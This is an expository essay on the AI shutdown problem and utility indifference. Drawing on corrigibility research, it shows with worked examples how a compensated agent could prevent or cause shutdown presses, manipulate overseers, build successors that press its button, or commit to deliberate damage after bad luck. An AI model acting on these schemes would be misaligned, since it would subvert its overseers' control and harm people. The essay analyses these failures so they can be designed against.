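# Commitments that tie human oversight to outcomes

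## The agent, the overseer and the stop button

An AI agent may work under a rule by which an overseer's intervention, such as a shutdown, an approval or an audit, changes what the agent does next or what score it receives. Such an intervention is called an *oversight event*. If the agent can arrange beforehand when oversight events will happen, it can sometimes raise its score without doing its job any better, or even while doing it worse. Researchers first worked out this problem for AI systems with an off-switch, but it can also arise without AI.

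A warehouse packer works for ten days. On five of them the conveyor belt runs and he packs 100 parcels a day. On the other five it jams first thing in the morning and he packs only 40, so his average is 70. Suppose his employer instead grades him only on days when the safety inspector does not send him home, which is reasonable because nobody should lose marks for obeying an inspector. The packer then asks a colleague to report his worn-out boots to the inspector on any morning when the belt jams. The inspector sends him home on all five bad days, and his average over the days that count is 100, though he has packed 500 parcels instead of 700. The belt jams as often as before, and his grade rose only because the bad days no longer count. His request to the colleague is a *commitment*, an act now that fixes what he, or somebody or something acting for him, will do later under stated conditions.

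### Averages over some of the cases

In decision theory, an *agent* is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm or a program. Its *policy* is the rule it follows, which specifies an action for every situation it might face. Its *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. Saying that a program "prefers" an outcome need only mean that it acts according to such a ranking. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that action. Under standard theory, the agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility.

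The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking it is worth 5 in any weather, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, for an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Since 5 is more than 4, the walker should take the umbrella.

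A *conditional expectation* is the average over only the cases in which a stated event occurs. If it stays dry, leaving the umbrella is worth 10 and carrying it is worth 5, so a walker scored only on dry walks does best to leave it behind. This distortion is fairly mild because the walker can't affect the weather, whereas the packer can affect the inspector. An agent whose actions help decide whether the event occurs can raise a conditional expectation either by making outcomes better or by moving bad outcomes out of the cases that count.

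The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. If we add 100 to the utility of every outcome, or double every utility, the agent makes the same choices as before. But when a designer stitches two utility functions together, adding a constant to only one of them can change what the agent does.

### A model with three steps

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied what they called "corrigible" agents, which tolerate or assist correction by their overseers. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to keep running, because it can do little for that goal once it has shut down. This hardly matters for a simple program, because the programmer can add a button that stops it. It starts to matter when the agent is capable enough to disable the shutdown code, block access to the button, talk the programmers out of pressing it, or build a second agent that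 has no button. The researchers used the button as a small case of correction that they could analyze mathematically, and did not expect anyone to put literal buttons on such systems.

Their model runs as follows. First the agent takes one action from a finite list. Then the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes a single observation, which reveals whether they pressed it and may carry other news as well, such as how a coin landed. Finally the agent takes a second action. It plans backwards: for every combination of first action and observation it works out the best second action, and then it chooses the first action with the highest expected utility, given that it will follow up in that way. In symbols,

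value of a₁ = Σ p(o ; a₁) × U(a₁, o, best a₂),

where the sum runs over the possible observations o, and p(o ; a₁) is the probability of observing o after taking the first action a₁. The thing to notice is that a₁ appears inside the probability. What the agent does first can change the chance of a press.

The programmers start with two utility functions. The *normal utility*, U_N, is the goal the agent should pursue if nobody stops it. It is only a first attempt at writing down what the programmers want, so they do not trust it, which is why they want a button. The *shutdown utility*, U_S, is the goal the agent should pursue once somebody presses. Assuming that the programmers already have a good U_S is generous, as the paper concedes. An agent halfway through putting up a building might endanger people nearby if it let go of its heavy machinery at once, and if it had to dismantle everything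 first, parts of it might need to keep running for days. But grant them both functions. The task is to combine U_N and U_S into one utility function U that meets five conditions:

1. If somebody presses the button, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get anyone else to press it.
4. When the agent builds helpers or successors, it has an incentive to build only ones that also obey shutdown commands.
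5. In every other respect the agent pursues U_N.

Later writers have mostly kept this list, with small changes. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reduces it to three requirements: the agent shuts down when the button is pressed, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues goals competently. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a construction that it says meets the first three conditions and the fifth from the original list, with an extension for the fourth.

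The third condition is the contentious one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops it, on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. That seems right for an agent that admits a dangerous mistake, since its overseers then learn something they need to know. It seems much less acceptable for an agent to get itself stopped whenever chance goes against it, which is the packer's trick. A design without the third condition will need another way to tell these two cases apart.

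Soares and colleagues want a utility function that never gives an agent an incentive to deceive its programmers or block the stop button. They reject the alternative of adding a penalty to the utility function for each bad behaviour. An agent that gains from misleading its programmers still gains from it after the designers add the penalty, so it has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that fall outside the official definition of deception. Even if the search never succeeds, the designers have built a machine that runs it. Soares and colleagues compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by installing a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

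### Why a fixed payoff for shutting down fails

The obvious way to combine U_N and U_S is to let U equal U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. In the simplest version, U_S assigns a fixed value to shutting down after a press and a smaller value to doing anything else. Any such pair of values makes the agent shut down once the button is pressed, so the first condition is easy to meet. The problem arises earlier, when the agent picks its first action and compares the branch where the button is pressed with the branch where it isn't.

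In an example with invented numbers, the agent expects 10 units of U_N if it works normally and nobody stops it, and the chance of a press is one half. Thornley calls its options Leave (don't influence whether the button is pressed), Prevent and Cause. Prevent cuts the chance of a press to 10%, Cause raises it to 90%, and each reduces U_N by 1 unit through wasted effort. If the payoff for shutting down is 5, then Leave is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, while Prevent is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6. The other entries are calculated the same way.

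| First action | Shutdown pays 5 | Shutdown pays 10 | Shutdown pays 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 7.5 | **10** | 12.5 |
| Prevent | **8.6** | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Cause | 5.4 | 9.9 | **14.4** |

In this example, the agent prefers Prevent over Leave when the payoff from shutdown is below 7.75, and Cause over Leave when it is above 10.25. For instance, the agent tries to prevent shutdown at a payoff of 5 and to cause it at a payoff of 15.

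Soares and colleagues prove the general version. Their Theorem 1 concerns any action that lowers U_N and makes a press less likely: there is always a threshold such that, if the shutdown payoff lies below it, the agent prefers that action to the honest default. Theorem 2 is the corresponding result for actions that make a press more likely, which the agent prefers when the payoff is too high. They add that an action can fit the mathematical description without being manipulative. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make its helpers obey shutdown commands. The effort lowers U_N, and the programmers are reassured and so less likely to press. Plenty of manipulation also doesn't fit the description. The theorems therefore show that a badly chosen payoff will reward some manipulation, but they don't classify which actions are manipulative.

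Setting the shutdown payoff too high can be dangerous, though it sounds like the more harmless of the two errors because the agent would at worst switch itself off. If the agent can't reach the button, it has to get the programmers to press it. They put the button there to stop the agent if it misbehaved, so misbehaving is the surest way to get them to press it. An agent with a large enough shutdown payoff might therefore do deliberate harm just to convince them to shut it down.

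The middle column of the table suggests a fix, which is to set the payoff equal to the best U_N the agent could get if nobody pressed the button. Then both branches are worth the same, and the agent has no reason to steer toward either. If the agent loses a lot of utility by manipulating the button, the two values only need to be roughly equal. The margin shrinks as that loss gets smaller, and for a capable agent the loss is presumably small. If Prevent and Cause make the agent lose 0.1 units instead of 1, the safe range runs only from about 9.8 to just over 10. If the agent loses nothing, only 10 itself is safe.

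The right payoff was 10 because of the agent's prospects at one moment, and it changes as they do. If a setback cuts those prospects to 4 while the payoff remains at 10, Leave is worth 7 and Cause is worth 9.3. If a windfall raises them to 20, Leave is worth 15 and Prevent is worth 18.1. Designers who fix the payoff in advance would have to anticipate every such change. The natural next step is a payoff that adjusts itself through a *compensation term*, which makes up for whatever the agent loses by stopping, so that it expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. This approach is called *utility indifference*, and the packer's trick reappears in it.

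### From the detonator to the button

Utility indifference is older than the three-step model. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a person holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI that means to defect will first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so this setup is less safe than it looks. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's utility function so that it assigns the same utility to an explosion as to the explosives failing to go off, and leaving the rest of the function unchanged.

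Armstrong explained the same idea to readers of the web forum LessWrong in *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. In his example, an AI that defects and ignores the observer has a 1% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the explosives. If it also tries to control the observer, the chance rises to 2%, since a plan with more parts has more ways to go wrong. An AI that loses nothing by exploding will choose the simpler plan and leave the observer alone, and the explosives will then almost certainly destroy it. *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, credits Armstrong's report with the first technical proposal for solving any part of the corrigibility problem, but judges that the proposal did not succeed.

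A reader raised the trick of arranging one's own shutdown almost at once, in the comments on the LessWrong post. The reader imagined an agent indifferent to dying that buys a lottery ticket with a 99% chance of losing 1 unit and a 1% chance of winning 99. The ticket is worth nothing on average, but the agent commits to dying if it loses. It then survives only if it wins, so if dying is worth as much as surviving is on average, the plan appears to be worth 99. Armstrong replied, and the reader conceded, that his definition equates the value of dying and surviving only between worlds that share the same history until the random event that sets off the explosives. By then the ticket has already lost in both worlds, so dying after a loss is worth exactly as much as living with it.

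Armstrong's answer depended on the decisive event being something like a quantum measurement, whose odds the agent couldn't shift. Five years later he co-wrote *Corrigibility* with Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The reader's trick works in that paper's set-up, where people press the button, the agent can influence whether they do, and the version of indifference being analysed bases its compensation only on the agent's first action.

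Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They report that they ran workshops on the puzzle with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and that nobody came up with a really good idea. They acknowledge that programmers can't read or set the utility function of a real AI system, and they compare the puzzle to a textbook exercise about a perfect sphere on a frictionless slope. One commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a LessWrong post that reprinted the material, objected that the 2015 paper considers only agents that maximise expected utility, and that the arguments for this restriction are weak. Thornley's theorems partly answer this objection because they cover a wider class of agents. They also show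 that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later.

The online resources tell the story as a conversation with a computer scientist who keeps proposing repairs. He suggests rescaling the two utility functions until they match, and is told that this works only briefly, until the agent's prospects change. The resources don't name his next idea, but it is equivalent to an agent that believes nobody can ever press the button. Such an agent has a reason to terrify its user after every setback, so as to "correlate setbacks with button-presses". It believes presses can't happen, so if setbacks come only with presses, it concludes that setbacks can't happen either.

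## Why compensating an agent for shutdown rewards it for being stopped after bad luck

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tested fixed payoffs on a simulated agent that ran a car factory. The public could press a button to stop petrol car production, and the agent could lobby for an earlier or later press. The agent refrained from lobbying only when an electric car earned exactly as much after the press as a petrol car had earned before it.

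Holtman credits Armstrong with the way around this, which is to program the agent to compute the balancing payment itself.

### The compensation term

Soares and colleagues build such a payment into their three-step model. If nobody presses the button, the combined utility U is simply U_N. If somebody does, U is U_S + f(a₁), where a₁ is the agent's first action and f is the compensation term:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

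Here E means an average, the vertical bar means "counting only the cases with", and the a₁ after the semicolon means the agent has taken that action. The first part of f is a bonus that gives the agent what it would have expected to get if nobody had pressed the button, so it has no reason to prevent a press. The second part is a penalty that subtracts what the agent expects to get from U_S when it shuts down, so a high U_S gives it no reason to cause a press. If the agent expects 10 from normal work and 3 from shutting down, f is 7, and the agent expects 3 + 7 = 10 if someone presses the button.

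The compensation f is already settled by the time the agent chooses its second action, and adding the same number to every option doesn't change which one is best. So after a press the agent picks whatever U_S ranks highest, as it would without the compensation. This is Theorem 3 of the 2015 paper, and it means that the agent shuts down when somebody presses the button. The same result keeps the definition from being circular, even though f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f.

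The next result concerns the first action. Let p be the chance of a press after a₁, N the average of U_N in the cases without a press, and S the average of U_S in the cases with one. The agent's expected utility, or score for short, is then

score = (1 − p) × N + p × (S + f)
= (1 − p) × N + p × (S + N − S)
= N.

The score of a first action no longer contains p or S. It equals E[U_N | no press; a₁], the average normal utility over the cases in which nobody presses. This condition is easy to reverse by mistake, because the agent receives its compensation when someone does press.

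Theorem 4 follows at once: of two first actions, the agent prefers the one with the higher N. In the earlier example, Leave now scores 10 while Prevent and Cause score 9, whatever value the designers give to shutting down. If a setback cuts the agent's prospects to 4, the scores become 4 and 3, and the agent still leaves the button alone. It won't give up any U_N, however little, merely to make a press more or less likely. (Nor will it give up any to make sure that the machines it builds can be stopped, which is a separate defect.)

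By Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action exactly as if it pursued U_N and believed that nobody would press the button. If nobody does, it continues to pursue U_N. Carey and Everitt (2023) restate the result in their own notation in *Human Control*, where the agent pursues its normal objective while "effectively assuming that a shutdown instruction cannot occur".

The design still fails both conditions, that the agent should not prevent a press and that it should not cause one. Theorem 4 rules out giving anything up to change how often somebody presses the button, but not to change when they press it, because the timing can change N.

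### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss worth 10 units of U_N if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build a tiny arm that will press its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Watching scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Building the arm scores 10, because only the cases where the button stays unpressed count, and in all of those the coin lands heads.

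The table shows where the extra 5 comes from, again assuming that shutting down is worth 3 under U_S and that nobody else presses the button.

| | Watch | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Agent receives after heads | 10 | 10 |
| Agent receives after tails | 0 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| Score | 5 | **10** |
| Average of U_N over all tosses | 5 | 5 |

The arm doesn't affect the coin, which lands heads half the time in either column, but it changes what the agent receives after tails. The bonus is supposed to replace what the agent would have earned without the press, which after tails is nothing. But f depends only on the agent's first action, not on how the coin lands. The bonus is therefore based on the average over all unpressed cases, and with the arm those are all cases where the coin landed heads. Soares and colleagues call this *managing the news*, meaning that the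 agent acts to make its evidence look favourable without making the world any better.

The agent would build the arm even if doing so lowered U_N. If building it reduces U_N by c units whichever way the coin lands, the arm scores 10 − c, which beats watching as long as c is less than 5. For instance, if c is 4, building the arm raises the score from 5 to 6 but cuts the average of U_N from 5 to 1.

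Shutting the agent down after tails loses nothing in this example, so the example can look harmless. Suppose instead that the agent could still do work worth 4 after tails. Watching then scores 7. Building the arm still scores 10, but the shutdown loses the work worth 4, so the agent produces 5 on average instead of 7. The warehouse packer example uses the same numbers, in tens of parcels.

The arm doesn't have to be very reliable either. If it fails to press after one in ten tails, then in 100 tosses it doesn't press after 50 heads and 5 tails. The score is then 500 / 55, or about 9.1.

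### Longer odds, larger gains

Suppose U_N is the number rolled on a die, which averages 3.5 if nothing interferes with the button. If a device presses the button after a 1, only the rolls from 2 to 6 count, and the agent's score rises to their average of 4. If the device also presses after a 2, the score rises to 4.5. Stopping the agent after a result raises the score whenever that result is below the average of those still counted, and each removal raises that average. Even a 4, which beats the original average of 3.5, is eventually worth removing, because once only 4, 5 and 6 remain, removing the 4 raises the average from 5 to 5.5. The score peaks at 6, when the device presses after every roll except a 6.

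Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 unit and has one chance in two million of paying 1,000,000, so the buyer loses half a unit on average. If the agent buys the ticket and also builds a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins, the plan scores 999,999, because only the winning case counts.

If a prize W comes with probability q and the alternative is nothing, the gamble's true value is q × W, but with a perfect device it scores W. The apparent gain is the difference, (1 − q) × W, which grows as the prize becomes less likely because the true value falls while the score stays the same. For a prize of 10, the gain is 5 at even odds and 9.9 at one chance in a hundred. The agent would even choose a one-in-a-billion chance of 10 over a sure 9, provided that it can easily arrange to be stopped if it loses. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might take wild gambles and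 have itself shut down after all but the best outcomes.

There must be some outcome after which nobody presses the button, because if a press were certain, the bonus would be an average over no cases. Armstrong noticed in 2010 that his own version of the calculation could end up dividing zero by zero for this reason. Carey and Everitt avoid the problem by assuming that a shutdown request is possible but not certain, whatever the agent does.

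An agent of this kind acts as if it owned an *outcome pump*, an imagined device that makes unlikely good outcomes happen and that some writers call an infinite improbability drive. The pump comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which uses it to show how hard it is to specify a wish. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If its owner chooses heads for a coin flip, the owner will see heads. The pump can also just shift the odds. If it resets time after 99% of heads and 1% of tails, an even chance becomes 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

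The arithmetic of the button is the same. If a device presses the button 99% of the time after heads and 1% of the time after tails, tails outnumber heads by 99 to 1 among the unpressed cases. But unlike the pump, which changes what happens to its owner, the device changes only which cases go into an average.

Yudkowsky adds that the pump breaks down if its owner asks for something too unlikely. A button-pressing device has a similar limit. Suppose a ticket has one chance in a million of winning, and the device fails to press the button after 1% of losing tickets. When the button isn't pressed, the chance that the ticket won is then only about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times better than the true odds but still far from certain. An agent that wants to gamble at very long odds therefore has a strong reason to make its device reliable.

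### Being stopped after good news

The same incentive can lead the agent to remove an arm. Suppose somebody has already installed one that presses the button when the coin lands *heads*. The unpressed cases are now all tails, so the score is 0. Removing the arm would raise the score back to 5, so the agent would give up as much as 5 points to remove it. If the arm pressed at random, regardless of the coin, removing it would gain the agent nothing.

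One formula covers all three arms. For results like the coin's, which the press itself doesn't alter,

score − average of U_N over all cases = Cov(U_N, no press) / P(no press).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if U_N tends to be high when nobody presses, negative if it tends to be low then, and zero if the two are unrelated. The right-hand side is 2.5 / 0.5 = 5 for the arm that presses on tails, −5 for the arm that presses on heads, and 0 for the random one. Utility indifference works as its designers intended in the random case. The agent cares about the button only to the extent that presses are correlated with good or bad luck. When they are, it has a reason to strengthen the link with bad luck and break the link with good luck.

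Breaking the link with good luck seems the more worrying of the two, because "good" here means good according to U_N, which the programmers don't trust. Suppose U_N measures a factory's output, and the agent finds a process that doubles the output but poisons a river. This scores very well under U_N, but it would make the programmers want to press the button. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that foresees such a reaction has an incentive to change the programmers so that they don't react that way. Changing them would violate the condition against preventing a press, whereas the arm that presses on tails violates the condition against causing one.

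The paper also mentions that an agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after bad luck, so that people stop it. (In that passage it calls heads the unlucky result, but it must mean tails.)

### What the argument assumes

The derivation rests on four premises:

1. The score depends on an average over the cases in which nobody presses the button.
2. The agent can influence which cases those are.
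3. When the agent acts, it doesn't yet know how well things will turn out.
4. The agent chooses the action with the highest score.

The first premise is about the averaging, and the problem can arise without any compensation. Arbital's entry on utility indifference considers a design that gives a fixed weight of three quarters to the average of U_N without a press and one quarter to the average of U_S after a press. An asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, and the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. Under the fixed weights, the agent behaves as if the chance of an impact were 25%. With the compensation term, it would behave as if the chance were zero.

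Designers can drop this premise by making the compensation depend on what has already happened, as Armstrong did in his original definition. The agent then receives nothing after tails, and the arm scores 5 minus whatever building it takes off the score. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a paper on agents that try to infer a human's goals, examines roughly this kind of compensation, equal to what the agent expects once it has reached a state where the button matters. The agent may still have a reason to avoid such states, or to turn itself into an agent without a button. The paper therefore suggests giving the agent what it would expect if it avoided shutdown. That is close to the bonus of Soares and colleagues, so designers who use it to remove the incentive to avoid the button may again reward the agent for being stopped after bad luck.

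*Corrigibility Transformation* also drops the first premise. Its design scores each action as though the agent would refuse any shutdown request without penalty, then adds a small reward for accepting. An agent that refuses to stop after tails still ends up with nothing, so it gains nothing by arranging for a request to arrive then. The assumption in this design is about how the agent responds to a request, whereas the compensation term uses only the cases in which no request comes. The LessWrong post *a shutdown problem proposal* offers another option, the do-operator, which is notation for setting a variable by outside intervention. Its agent acts as though nothing in the world would cause the shutdown button to be pressed.

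Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event *riggable* if the agent's policy can change its probability, and unriggable if it can't. The second premise needs more than an unriggable button. Suppose the programmers press the button in half of all runs, chosen at random, and the agent manages to make those presses fall on the runs where the coin lands tails. The overall chance of a press is one half whether or not the agent does this, so the press is unriggable, but the score rises from 5 to 10. A record of how often people stopped the agent would show nothing unusual. To prevent this, the press has to be *uninfluenceable*, meaning it depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't alter.

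An agent compensated for shutdown still bets badly. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare an agent that is convinced a coin can't land heads with one that knows the true odds but gets a fixed reward whenever it lands heads. Both will bet on tails at any odds, since the second agent's reward is the same however much it loses on heads. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief. In the same way, the compensated agent bets as if nobody will press the shutdown button. It would accept a bet that wins 1 unit if nobody presses and loses 100 if somebody does. At an even chance of a press, the bet loses 49.5 units on average, but it adds 1 to the agent's score. The agent could lose everything it owns through such bets, though it can't change how it is overseen.

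If the third premise fails, the agent can't gain by arranging to be stopped only after bad luck. It has no reason to build a device for a die with 3.5 on every face, or for a coin that has already landed in plain view. The problem didn't show up in the example with Leave, Prevent and Cause because, unlike in most real tasks, each first action had only one possible result without a press, so choosing when to be stopped couldn't improve the average.

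On the fourth premise, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that philosophers have challenged the picture of AI agents as goal maximisers, and that even a maximiser may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want. If U_N subtracted more than 5 units for tampering with the button, the agent would leave the coin alone. But the penalty has to be larger than the apparent gain, which was 5 for the coin and about a million for the lottery ticket. The programmers would also be relying on the untrusted U_N to include a large enough penalty.

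An agent may also fail to exploit the score because it can't plan for being stopped. This happens with Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of actions by trial and error. According to Arbital's entry, a Q-learner values each situation by the best action available in it, even if somebody keeps forcing it to do something else. Interruptions therefore don't change its estimates, and it learns neither to seek nor to avoid them. The entry attributes this to a kind of blindness to interruptions, which a more general agent that understood what a shutdown would do to its goals probably wouldn't share.

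## What the power to commit adds

The arm in the coin example is a commitment. The agent builds the arm before the toss, and afterwards the arm presses the button without any further decision. An agent that can't reach its own button has no use for such an arm. It needs people to press the button, and it needs to be sure before the toss that if the coin lands tails, it will do whatever makes them press. Strategists have studied since the 1950s how anyone can be sure of their own future actions in this way, often in the context of bargaining and nuclear deterrence.

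### Threats, warnings and credibility

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes a legally binding bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by giving up a choice. But the bet no longer binds him if the third person releases him, and the seller could offer that person a small sum to do so.

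A *conditional commitment* fixes a response instead of a single act, as when a shop advertises that it will match any competitor's price. Schelling uses *threat* for a conditional commitment to do something that one would clearly prefer not to do when the time comes. One of his examples is a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. Schelling calls the announcement a *warning* if the speaker would want to carry out the act anyway, as when a householder says he will call the police on a trespasser.

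A threat is *credible* if the other side has reason to believe the speaker will carry it out. Slantchev (2014), in *Credible Commitments*, lists three ways to make a threat credible: reduce one's freedom of action, change one's later payoffs, or manipulate the risk. Later game theorists built credibility into their definitions. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces much of that work back to Schelling's book. That work includes the *sequential equilibrium*, in which every part of a player's plan must still be the best choice if the time comes to carry it out.

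Schelling's bargainers commit themselves in order to change what someone else decides, so they have to make sure the other person knows about the commitment. The agent at the button doesn't need to tell anyone, because the arm works whether or not anyone knows about it. An agent that plans to alarm its overseers also does best if they take the alarm at face value. Overseers therefore can't expect the agent to announce its commitments.

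### An arm, a successor or a resolve

A driver going too fast to stop has removed the option of backing down, so other drivers have to give way. Similarly, once the arm is in place, the agent has nothing left to decide after tails.

Schelling also describes people who hand the decision to someone else, as when a government gives the power to punish to sadists because they will want to use it. The agent can do this by building a successor, a second AI whose goal is to press the first one's button after tails, or to cause enough trouble that the overseers press it. Like the arm, this violates the condition that Soares and colleagues set against causing a press. Their separate condition on helpers requires only that helpers obey shutdown commands, and the online resources for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies likewise call for an agent that installs the same button on every robot it builds.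 Neither requirement rules this out, because a robot with a working button of its own can still press its maker's.

Finally, people can make backing down more painful, such as by arranging to look like cowards in public if they don't act. An agent that builds nothing and only resolves to behave alarmingly after tails needs something similar, because when tails comes up, carrying out the plan has to be worth more to it than dropping it. Overseers can dismantle an arm or switch off a successor, but a resolve is the hardest of these commitments to find.

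### Doing damage after tails

Soares and colleagues give no numbers for the agent that "may precommit to taking destructive actions" after bad luck, but the coin example makes it easy to supply some.

As before, heads is worth 10 units of U_N and tails nothing. The agent commits itself to doing 20 units of damage after tails. The overseers stop an agent that is doing damage with probability r, and they never stop it otherwise. Suppose r is 0.9 and the agent goes through 100 tosses. The 50 heads bring in 500 units, and nobody presses. After the 50 tails the agent does damage, and the overseers stop it 45 times. The other 5 times they miss it, which costs 100 units. The score counts only the cases without a press, so it is 400 / 55, or about 7.3. By just watching the coin, the agent would score 5. In general,

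score = (5 − 10(1 − r)) / (1 − r/2).

The numerator adds up U_N over the cases without a press, and the denominator is the chance that nobody presses.

| Chance that overseers stop a damaging agent (r) | Chance of no press | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 7.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.525 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 |

The commitment beats watching only if r is above 0.8, because below that too many of the damaging runs stay in the average. As r rises past 0.8, the score climbs toward the 10 that a perfect arm would give. If the agent does its damage before anyone can stop it, the average of U_N over all tosses is −5 in every row. With the arm alone, that average was 5, so an agent that has to work through its overseers is much more destructive than one that can press the button itself.

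This result is uncomfortable because r measures how good the overseers are at their job. Careless overseers, who catch half of all damaging runs, give the agent no reason to do damage, but vigilant overseers do. The usual advice for a dangerous machine is to watch it closely and stop it at the first sign of harm, but following that advice gives this agent a reason to cause harm deliberately.

The agent benefits from the overseers' ability to tell a damaging run from a quiet one. Suppose they also stop quiet runs with probability s. The commitment then helps the agent only if damaging runs go unstopped less than one fifth as often as quiet runs do, that is, if 1 − r is less than (1 − s)/5. Overseers with an r of 0.95 could remove the incentive by raising s to 0.75, which means stopping three out of every four runs in which nothing is wrong.

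The threshold also depends on the size of the damage. For damage of D units it is D / (D + 5), where 5 is the score for watching, so it is 0.5 for damage of 5 and about 0.95 for damage of 100. Measures that limit how much harm the agent can do therefore also lower the threshold for its plan, though they reduce the harm as well. If overseers react more reliably to bigger disasters, the agent may prefer a bigger one. Suppose they stop damage of 5 with probability 0.6, damage of 20 with probability 0.9 and damage of 100 with probability 0.99. The scores are then about 5.7, 7.3 and 8.9, so the agent chooses damage of 100.

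### Would the agent go through with it?

Once the coin has landed tails, the agent has to decide whether to do the damage. It may seem to have no reason left to do so, because the damage can't change how the coin landed.

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, gives the classic case of a plan that falls apart in this way. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day and do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention, and if you pass, the money is in your account by morning, hours before the time for drinking. By the afternoon you'll have no reason to drink. You know this at midnight, so you find it very hard to form the intention, however much you want the money. Kavka concludes that a person can't intend something just because the intention pays, since intentions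 depend on reasons for the act itself. One way out is to create such a reason, for instance by signing a contract that gives everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't drink. (The billionaire's terms forbid this.)

The compensated agent has more reason to carry out its plan than Kavka's drinker, because its compensation comes afterwards. The compensation term f depends only on the agent's first action, so the toss doesn't change it. When r is 0.9, the agent receives about 7.3 if somebody presses the button. After tails, it gets 0 if it does nothing and 0.9 × 7.3 − 0.1 × 20, or about 4.5, if it does damage, so it does damage. In Schelling's terms, its plan is a warning and not a threat, because the agent will want to carry it out when the time comes.

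The two decisions always agree in this example. Tails comes up half the time, so planning to do damage changes the score before the toss by exactly half as much as doing the damage changes it after tails. The two changes therefore always have the same sign, which flips at an r of 0.8. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* restates a theorem of Thornley's with a similar conclusion, that an agent will reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects after a press to what it expects without one. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the resulting prospects, not about the manipulation itself. Here the manipulation lowers the score whenever the overseers miss it, and that loss creates the threshold.

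Even an agent that will do the damage anyway gains something by binding itself beforehand if the designers try to discourage damage through U_S. Suppose an ordinary shutdown is worth 3 under U_S, and a shutdown after deliberate damage is worth −7. Suppose also that people occasionally press the button for unrelated reasons, so that f has some cases to average over. If f is calculated on the assumption that the agent will behave well, it is 5 − 3 = 2. An agent that does damage after tails then gets −7 + 2 = −5 if the overseers stop it and −20 if they don't. Both are worse than the 0 it gets for doing nothing, so the punishment discourages damage.

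Now suppose the agent's first action is to build a successor that is certain to do the damage after tails. The formula calculates f from that first action, so the expected value of shutdown is now about −7. Subtracting this raises f to roughly 7.3 + 7 = 14.3. After a press the agent gets −7 + 14.3, which is 7.3 again. The penalty part of f is meant to cancel a high U_S, but it also cancels a low one, so the agent's commitment offsets the punishment in advance.

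All of this depends on f adding the same amount for a press however the coin lands. Soares and colleagues note that in a longer task f would need a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history, the record of what the agent has done and seen so far. If that record already contains tails when the agent decides whether to do damage, f adds correspondingly less for a press, and the agent has no reason to provoke one or to commit to provoking one.

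### When the overseers know, or commit first

So far we have taken r as a given fact about the overseers. But the overseers might find out about the agent's commitment, or choose r with the agent in mind.

Knowledge that comes after the damage has begun is of little use to the overseers. Schelling compares commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", under which two people may both have helped cause an accident, but one had the last chance to prevent it. A person who commits himself leaves that last chance to the other side. Overseers who see the agent doing damage can press the button or let the damage continue, and pressing is the better choice even if they know the agent wants them to press.

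Suppose instead that they search the agent before the toss, find its commitment half of the time, and shut it down whenever they do. This halves the damage but doesn't deter the agent. The early shutdowns don't depend on how the coin would have landed, so they drop out of the average and the score stays at 7.3. Threatening to shut this agent down if it is caught plotting is useless, because the compensation has made it indifferent to being shut down. Removing the commitment and letting the agent carry on would do more good. Doing that in half of all runs lowers the score to about 5.8, and doing it in every run lowers it to 5.

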